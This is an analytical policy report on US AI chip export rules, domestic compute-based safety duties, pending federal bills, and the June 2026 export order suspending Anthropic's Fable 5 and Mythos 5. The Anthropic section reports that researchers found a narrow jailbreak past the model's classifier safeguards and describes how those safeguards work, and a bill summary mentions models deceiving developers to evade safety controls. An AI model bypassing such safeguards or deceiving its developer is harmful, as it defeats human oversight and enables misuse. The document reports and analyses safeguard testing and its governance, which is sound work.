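The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule deleted entry 4E091, the country caps and the two kinds of approved operator. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept an exception for chips bound for factories and warehouses, so manufacturers don't need a licence at each step of production.

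The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules said "artificial intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that it is following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an ordinary AI chip such as the H100. The new wording could cause confusion in talks on a safety agreement, because Scher and colleagues' draft reserves the term for AI capable of destroying humanity, while the American usage covers even spam filters.

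#### Data centres with Chinese customers

The rule also covers rented compute. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to an overseas data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. BIS will consider applications case by case. The official text covers data centres anywhere abroad, depending on who their customers are, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as applying to data centres inside embargoed countries.

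The limit is low compared with frontier training. A cluster of 760 H100s would need about four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1. The limit leaves more room for running finished models, which BIS also wanted to restrict. A cluster of 760 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, could hold about 47 copies of Kimi K3.

An operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting its chips between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the 12,000,000 limit applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, although combining them for one training run could make the sites linked. BIS also closed another loophole by applying the control to American chips that a manufacturer has built into a foreign product, however small a part of the product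 they are.

The licence requirement can also apply after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

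All of this requires operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shoppers and social media users see. BIS said these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips in Singapore to recommend products, provided it doesn't use them to train a chatbot.

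#### Chips for five countries

The other main part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Brazil's inclusion fits Carnegie's 2025 prediction that country-by-country controls would push smuggling towards places such as Latin America, though BIS may have had other reasons. Singapore was reviewing the new controls the day after BIS released them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

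Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the five-country licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the exemption depends on monthly reports, and Morrison Foerster says whoever ships or transfers the chips must file those reports. The exemption doesn't cover the rental requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must still check for Chinese customers.

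BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, require more licences, lower their standing in the export control system or put companies involved on the Entity List. At least publicly, the new rule relies much more on penalties than the Diffusion Rule, which offered governments more chips in return for assurances.

### What a safety regime could keep

Aggregate thresholds are probably the most useful part of both rules. The control list's 4,800 TPP threshold applies to a single chip, but the danger of a training run depends on how many chips work together and for how long. An aggregate limit covers clusters of many weak chips as well as clusters of fewer strong ones, and the provision on linked sites extends it to training across several data centres. Because the limit is measured in TPP, it also adjusts for better hardware. If a chip were four times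 as powerful as the H100, 190 of them would reach 12,000,000 TPP.

TPP measures only speed, so a limit on cluster size can't by itself limit the total operations used in training. The Diffusion Rule therefore used TPP for hardware and total operations for models. A safety regime could do the same, with a TPP threshold for registering a cluster and an operations threshold for testing the models it produces. The operations threshold would also have to count further training of an existing model. Entry 4E091 did so, though it let developers of published models add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was greater, without losing their exemption.

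Customer checks would need less change than almost any other part of the controls. Since November 2026, an operator renting out large amounts of compute has had to ask who the customer is and who owns it. Under a safety regime, the operator would also ask what the customer planned to train and whether the customer had registered the run, much as banks ask for the source of a large deposit. These checks depend on honest answers, and a customer that intends to break the rules has good reason to lie about both its plans and its ownership.

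The licence for a change of use addresses a problem that ordinary export licences don't, which is that chips last for years and a buyer can switch a cluster from running hospital software to training a frontier model without moving it. A safety regime could likewise require approval when an operator starts large-scale training on chips it bought for something else. The change would be hard to notice, however. BIS can sometimes learn of a new Chinese customer from contracts, payments or corporate records, but an owner that switches its own chips to training needs no contract with anyone.

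The exemption for recommender systems shows that BIS is willing to regulate chips by what they are used for as well as by who uses them. Similar exemptions would make a safety regime cheaper for most businesses. They would also give operators a reason to claim that their work is harmless, so inspectors would need a way to check that a cluster registered for recommendations wasn't training anything else.

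The Diffusion Rule's approvals for data centres would also be worth reviving, because they were the only part of either rule that offered a company more compute in return for meeting conditions. Belfield and O'Keefe propose a similar exchange for countries. A safety regime could add model testing to the security conditions and drop the ceilings based on nationality.

### Two identical clusters in Malaysia

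Suppose an American cloud provider and a Malaysian company with no Chinese shareholders each build a data centre near Johor Bahru with 10,000 H100s, or about 158 million TPP. The two sites have the same design, equally good staff and the same precautions against theft. At 40% of peak speed, either cluster could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in 111 days.

Under the Diffusion Rule, the American provider could have built its cluster as an approved universal operator, but the 7% limit would have required it to own at least 143,000 H100s worldwide. The Malaysian company could have become an approved national operator or applied for an ordinary licence, which would have used up a fifth of its country's cap. Both operator approvals came with security conditions, so the rule treated the two clusters somewhat alike.

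The November 2026 rule separates them at the point of sale:

| Activity | American-owned cluster | Malaysian-owned cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the 10,000 chips | No licence, but the exporter reports the sale | Licence |
| Renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese drug company | Licence | Licence |
| Renting 700 chips to the same company | No licence | No licence under the rental requirement |
| Renting 5,000 chips to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No licence | No licence under the rental requirement |
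| Training a model that is very good at hacking | No licence | No licence, unless the original one restricts it |

The difference at the point of sale makes some sense as a way to prevent smuggling. An American parent company has assets and managers that US prosecutors can easily reach, and the reports give BIS a record of where the chips went. A Malaysian company may be just as honest, but BIS would have less power over it if it broke the rules.

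The exemption prevents BIS from using licences where they would be more useful for safety. BIS can attach conditions to the Malaysian company's licence, and could in principle ask it to report large training runs. The American provider needs no licence, so BIS has none to attach such conditions to, even though American companies are the most likely to train a dangerous model first.

The location of a customer's headquarters is also a poor guide to how it will use compute. The Chinese drug company in the table needs a licence for 1,000 chips, even if it is looking for a new antibiotic. A Canadian start-up could rent all 10,000, train the hacking model without testing it and post the weights online, where anyone, including the drug company, could download them. Neither data centre would need a licence to serve the start-up, because the start-up is Canadian and the rule no longer covers weights.

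A company's headquarters can change, too. If the Malaysian owner sold its business to an American cloud provider, the next shipment of chips would no longer need a licence, even if the same staff kept training the same model in the same building.

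## Extending compute-based duties to American developers

A safety regime would have to cover American companies early on, because they train most of the leading models and own most of the chips. Export law covers little of what they do at home. Since 2023 the White House, BIS, several states and members of Congress have tried to fill that gap, often by basing a developer's duties on how much compute it uses for training.

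### Where export law stops

ECRA's licence requirements mostly apply to exports, re-exports and foreign transfers. A company that trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights on its own servers does none of these. If its staff are American, it needs no licence, whether the training run uses 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁸.

The deemed-export rule reaches into American laboratories to some extent, because they employ many foreigners. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70%. However, many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule doesn't count as foreign. A company also needs a licence only for technology that BIS controls, and in November 2026 BIS deleted the only control list entry written for model weights. Even with such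 an entry, a licence would determine which employees may see a model, not whether anyone has to test it.

ECRA also covers Americans, at home or abroad, who work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, or who support certain foreign military and intelligence services. BIS could perhaps use this power against a developer that knowingly helped a weapons programme, but it would be much harder to use against a company that trains a general-purpose model and learns only afterwards what the model can do. In June 2026 BIS applied export law to an American developer, Anthropic, but the order restricted foreigners' access to two finished models and set no rules for training.

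### The reporting rule of 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied instead on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey companies about industries that matter to national defence. That power doesn't depend on an export, so BIS could use it to question an American company about work done entirely within the United States.

BIS turned the order into a proposed regulation in September 2024. A company would have had to notify BIS if, within the next six months, it planned either of two things:

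- to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- to acquire or build a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter. BIS would then have sent them questions about their training activities, their physical and computer security, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

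A developer with 50,000 H100s in Texas would have been at about half the cluster threshold, so it would not have had to report its chips. If it planned to use all of them for a single 58-day run, which would pass 10²⁶ operations, it would have had to report the run in advance. It would not have had to report two runs of half that size, although each would have used more compute than Llama 3.1.

BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on paperwork. That is a small burden for firms that spend billions on chips. But the rule would only have let BIS collect information, not order a company to run a particular test or stop training. Foreign governments would not have learned much from it, because the Defense Production Act keeps survey answers confidential.

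Belfield's plan for domestic rules, published in September 2024, treated the executive order's notices as its first step. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. A new president can end any duty that rests on an executive order in the same way, which is a serious weakness for an agreement that other countries would have to rely on for decades.

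### Customer checks for cloud providers

In January 2024 BIS had also proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyber attacks. BIS wanted to stop foreign hackers from using rented American computers to hide their identities. It didn't finalise the rule before the Biden administration ended.

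American customers would only have had to show that they were American. If a Canadian start-up had rented 10,000 chips to train a model for hacking, the provider would have had to report the start-up to the Commerce Department, but it would not have had to report an Ohio start-up that did the same.

Extending the checks to Americans would be simple in practice, since providers have to ask all customers where they are from anyway. The obstacle is legal, because BIS based the proposal on emergency powers over transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and those powers don't cover one American company renting computing power from another.

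### State laws in California and New York

States don't have this problem, because they can regulate companies that do business within their borders. California's legislature passed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy led state legislators to focus more on transparency and less on liability.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which the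 EU's rules largely do not cover.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments it resembles SB 53, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in May 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging in American states and abroad that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks.

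These laws apply to the Texas developer if it does business in California, as nearly every large AI company does. But they let the company decide what counts as safe enough, and the state can then punish it for breaking its own plan. Neither state can block a release. The fines are also small compared with what developers spend on hardware. They are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about a thousand times the New York maximum.

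### The voluntary review of June 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year opposing state safety laws. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the administration's position changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyber attacks, in April 2026. On 2 June the President signed an executive order creating a voluntary 30-day review of new models' cyber abilities before release. As Graylin and Rosenwasser point out, the order expressly disclaims any licensing system.

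In practice companies have found it hard to refuse. Later in June OpenAI showed the government its new model, GPT-5.6, before a planned public launch. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites a news report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and concludes that releases now need the government's approval. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because BIS had just restricted access to Anthropic's models.

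A White House body called the SI Force has since gone further, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

This arrangement has already delayed a major release, which neither the reporting rule nor the state laws could have done. But it officially addresses cyber attacks, and it applies shortly before release, when training is finished and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. It also has no published approval criteria, so another government couldn't easily copy it or check that officials treat every company alike.

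### Three bills before Congress

Congress could give these duties a firmer basis. Three bills under consideration in December 2026 would each put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, but none has become law.

The FRONTIER Act, which has the longest history, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft's scope was close to that of the state laws, but it applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its penalties were far higher than the states'. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the maximum as $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million.

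The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

In July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports, and license private organisations to verify compliance. Reportable incidents would include theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or deployment, according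 to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as writing the administration's current practice into law.

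The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violators would face civil penalties and that officials could stop a model in an emergency.

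| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or verifies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
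| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |

Suppose the Texas developer trains a model that is very good at hacking and uses it for its own research without selling it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test the model before that internal use. The MONITOR Act requires approval at release, so the company might not need approval for internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend largely on whether the outside verifiers noticed the danger and the regulator acted on their report.

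The SAFE AI Act would also be the first of these bills to regulate the pace of development. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already tests advanced models, could make companies keep a set level of human oversight and obey limits on how quickly capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Chips are the most obvious input, so CAISI could presumably cap the compute that an American company uses for development, which export law has never allowed BIS to do.

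Hashim and colleagues mention no link in any of the bills to export licences or chip supply. A developer that broke the rules could lose the right to release a model, but it could still buy chips. Belfield proposed letting a company gather enough chips for frontier training only if it accepted oversight. That would require a new power over domestic sales. But the Commerce Secretary would oversee both the regulator and BIS, and could have them share information about clusters and their owners.

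The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given the current pace of AI development.

### Whether the United States has to go first

Supporters of a global regime have a practical reason to want such a law. Under Belfield's plan, countries that make chips would sell them in bulk only to states whose domestic rules the international agency had approved. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to give notice of training runs, so it would probably fail the review, and Taiwan would then have to stop sending Nvidia's chips to America. Taiwan is very unlikely to do that, so the regime's founders would have to exempt the United States or wait for Congress to pass a law.

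Exempting American developers would place the burden only on their foreign rivals. If Washington says that large training runs are dangerous but regulates only foreign ones, other governments could reasonably suspect that it mainly wants to protect its lead.

States sometimes accept unequal terms, as those without nuclear weapons did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in the 1960s West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their civilian nuclear industries and spare American competitors. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to international inspectors, and an agreement to do so came into force in 1980. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so inspecting its plants did little to prevent proliferation, but the offer helped address the commercial complaint. Exempting American AI companies from compute-based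 duties would draw the same complaint abroad, and a stronger one, because those companies dominate the market.

#### Slowing the leading country

The main objection is that safety rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that heavy rules can entrench existing firms in a fast-moving industry, and they cite Europe's near-absence from frontier AI. But they deny that China is racing without rules. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and file public-facing models with the internet regulator before launch, and they had completed filings for more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

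That record shows that review before release can coexist with rapid development. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because China's reviews also serve political censorship and apply to services offered to the public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous model for its own use without filing for review.

How much American rules would reduce the country's lead in AI depends on what they delay. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of that lead, which averages seven months, but only if all work stopped during the review. In practice, the developer can keep using the model internally and start training the next one. Quarterly reports would delay developers even less. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development, however, are meant to slow progress, so the objection that rules erode the American lead would be strong if Congress used them without a similar promise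 from Beijing. The United States could instead offer these limits in exchange for such a promise.

Some developers have changed their minds about blocking powers. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, endorsed mandatory testing, with government power to stop unsafe releases. But a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to using existing powers to stop a dangerous model.

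#### Relying on existing law

Hashim's criticism gives some support to the view that no new statute is necessary. The government has already delayed GPT-5.6 by asking for a delay, states require safety plans, and injured people can sue. A badly written federal law could replace this pressure with weaker duties that are harder to change.

The present arrangement has worked so far because companies wanted to stay on good terms with the administration. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argue that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. They want binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits, and they want states to keep the right to go further.

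Existing law is even weaker as a basis for an international agreement. California can't sign a treaty or promise Japan that inspectors may enter a data centre in Texas. The President can make promises, but a successor can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. A statute would be harder to undo. Foreign governments could also compare its published duties with their own, although they would still have to judge whether the Commerce Department enforced those duties against America's largest companies.

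## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American developer, to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. The order relied on the same statute as the chip controls and took the form of an is-informed letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022, but it had nothing to do with chips and set no compute threshold. The order, which lasted 18 days, was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

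### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic said had the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation. When they detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered instead.

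The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested these safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, although the British institute made some progress towards one. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

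Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the problem was minor. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to send either model to any destination, or to give access to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

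Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its engineers met officials at the Commerce Department three days later. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and that both their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

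### The dispute over the danger

The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was and how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon. A senior White House official quoted by IAPP called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

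Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had found only minor software flaws. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including a small one of its own.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem because it had recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at more than $900 billion. But the government has published no evidence for its more serious account. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged both the original and the repaired safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

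Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to remove it.

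### OpenAI's parallel case

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. OpenAI was responding to a request from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request was separate from the export order, although the timing made it look as if the order had spread to a second company.

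OpenAI said a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

The order against Anthropic probably made such requests harder to refuse. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process.

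### The legal theory

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

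For either provision to apply, giving someone access to Fable 5 has to count as exporting it. That is doubtful, because a user never receives the model. The user sends a request over the internet, Anthropic's servers run the model, and only the answer comes back. There are three things that the Commerce Department might claim to be controlling:

| Possible target | Argument for control | Difficulty |
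|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | They may contain information needed to make controlled items | Lutnick named the models, not any kind of answer |
| Any use of the model | Foreign users gain its abilities | BIS has said that remote use of software is not an export |

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best legal fit, but a control on the weights would affect only employees with access to them, possibly including the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

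His argument about answers is more promising for the government. The EAR define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking software. An answer containing that information would reach the user. But most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the classifiers could not reliably block the dangerous ones, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

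The third theory, that any use is an export, comes closest to what Lutnick ordered. The deemed-export rule applies to foreigners inside the United States only if a company "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that seeing a model's answers does not meet that test. In 2016 BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

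The BIS advice that rented computing capacity falls outside the EAR also applies to remote use of cloud software, as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. The advice was still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. This is weak evidence, though, because the bill had not become law and Congress sometimes spells out powers that an agency may already have.

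The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The comparison works well for foreigners in the United States but is less helpful for users abroad, because sending a finished program out of the country can be an export.

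The policy argument for controlling access is stronger than the legal one. A foreign intelligence service can get a model's help to break into a power company's network without owning a copy of the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights stay in the United States while people around the world use the model's abilities. He questions whether laws written to control things can govern abilities. The November 2026 rule on rented compute mostly avoids this difficulty because BIS attached the licence requirement to physical chips in overseas data centres.

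The order's worldwide scope raises a separate problem, since section 744.22 concerns only certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner. The Commerce Department could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer might pose as a Dutch customer, but the officer could also pose as an American, and the order did not require a licence for Americans in the United States.

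Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later the government withdrew the restrictions, so the court had no order left to block.

### No interagency review

An ordinary export licence application goes to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy for review. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order against Anthropic did not go through that review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters follow a different process and do not require the other departments' formal approval.

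Four House members, two from each party, had raised this issue a month earlier in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They pointed out that section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed those steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them.

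Kessler's answer fits section 744.22(b) better than section 4817. The government therefore has to choose between section 744.22(b), which is quick but limited to military intelligence in certain countries, and section 4817, which is broader but, on the members' reading, requires a slower process. Lutnick cited both provisions to impose a worldwide restriction within hours.

When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler denied that the order was a response to a phone call. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to CAISI. If Anthropic has described CAISI's later view of the original safeguards correctly, it is hard to see why those safeguards justified an emergency order.

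### What Anthropic promised

The order quickly produced safety commitments. According to DW, Lutnick told Anthropic that he was lifting the restrictions because it had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

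Anthropic's own account is more detailed:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and compute for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

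It also trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the method Amazon found, although it interrupts harmless programming work more often. The arrangement resembled conditional access for a single company. The government cut off the model's users, who got it back after the developer accepted conditions. A Commerce Department spokesman emphasised how fast the government had acted. Congress had been debating AI safety laws for years without getting comparable promises from any developer.

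But the promises are hard to enforce, because Anthropic did not say who decides whether a new model is advanced enough for early testing, or what happens if the government dislikes the results. They also bind only Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the outcome as "alignment" with American interests. Other governments have no right to see the test results or object to a release.

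The government also published no standard for deciding when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model over a narrow one would stop nearly every new release if the government treated all companies that way. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

- how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools
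- how many kinds of attack they help with
- how easily someone could turn them into a real attack
- how easily others could find them

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first. A developer has an interest in a lenient scoring system, but other companies would know what to expect even under a strict one.

On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Some supporters of AI oversight agreed. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected more broadly. It argued that every AI model, like any other software, will have weaknesses that need patching, and asked whether the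 government could now shut down an American laboratory whenever someone reported one.

### A hazard in the model, a rule about nationality

The government's stated concern was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, which worked the same way whoever was typing. The licence requirement depended on the user's nationality and location:

| Person using Fable 5 | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American in Ohio planning to hack a bank | No |
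| A Chinese citizen with permanent residence, working in California | No |
| An American tourist in Paris | Yes |
| A British engineer protecting a hospital in London | Yes |
| A Canadian on a work visa repairing the safeguards at Anthropic | Yes, until the government changed the terms |

If Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality and location, it could have complied by blocking foreigners and leaving the flawed model, unfixed, available to Americans in the United States. The order protected people from American hackers only because Anthropic lacked those checks and shut everyone out. A developer with better identity checks could keep most of its American revenue during a similar order, so it would have less reason to agree to safety conditions.

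Concern about China may also have shaped the order. According to Semafor, American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Nationality is relevant to that worry, but restricting those partners would have addressed it without cutting off the hospital in London.

### Foreign customers and other suppliers

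Many people outside the United States lost a tool without warning and did not know when they would get it back. Semafor reported that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) treated the shutdown as a reason for countries to build their own AI. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, argued that the order may have responded to a real security concern and should not be read as a deliberate attack on Europe.

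James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, claimed that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. He expected China to benefit most, because its open models are cheap and no government can switch off a downloaded copy. He also thought the administration had exaggerated the danger, since other countries already had strong hacking abilities. Lewis gave no sales figures or examples of customers who had switched, and access returned within three weeks, so his claim is stronger evidence that customers lost trust than that suppliers lost business.

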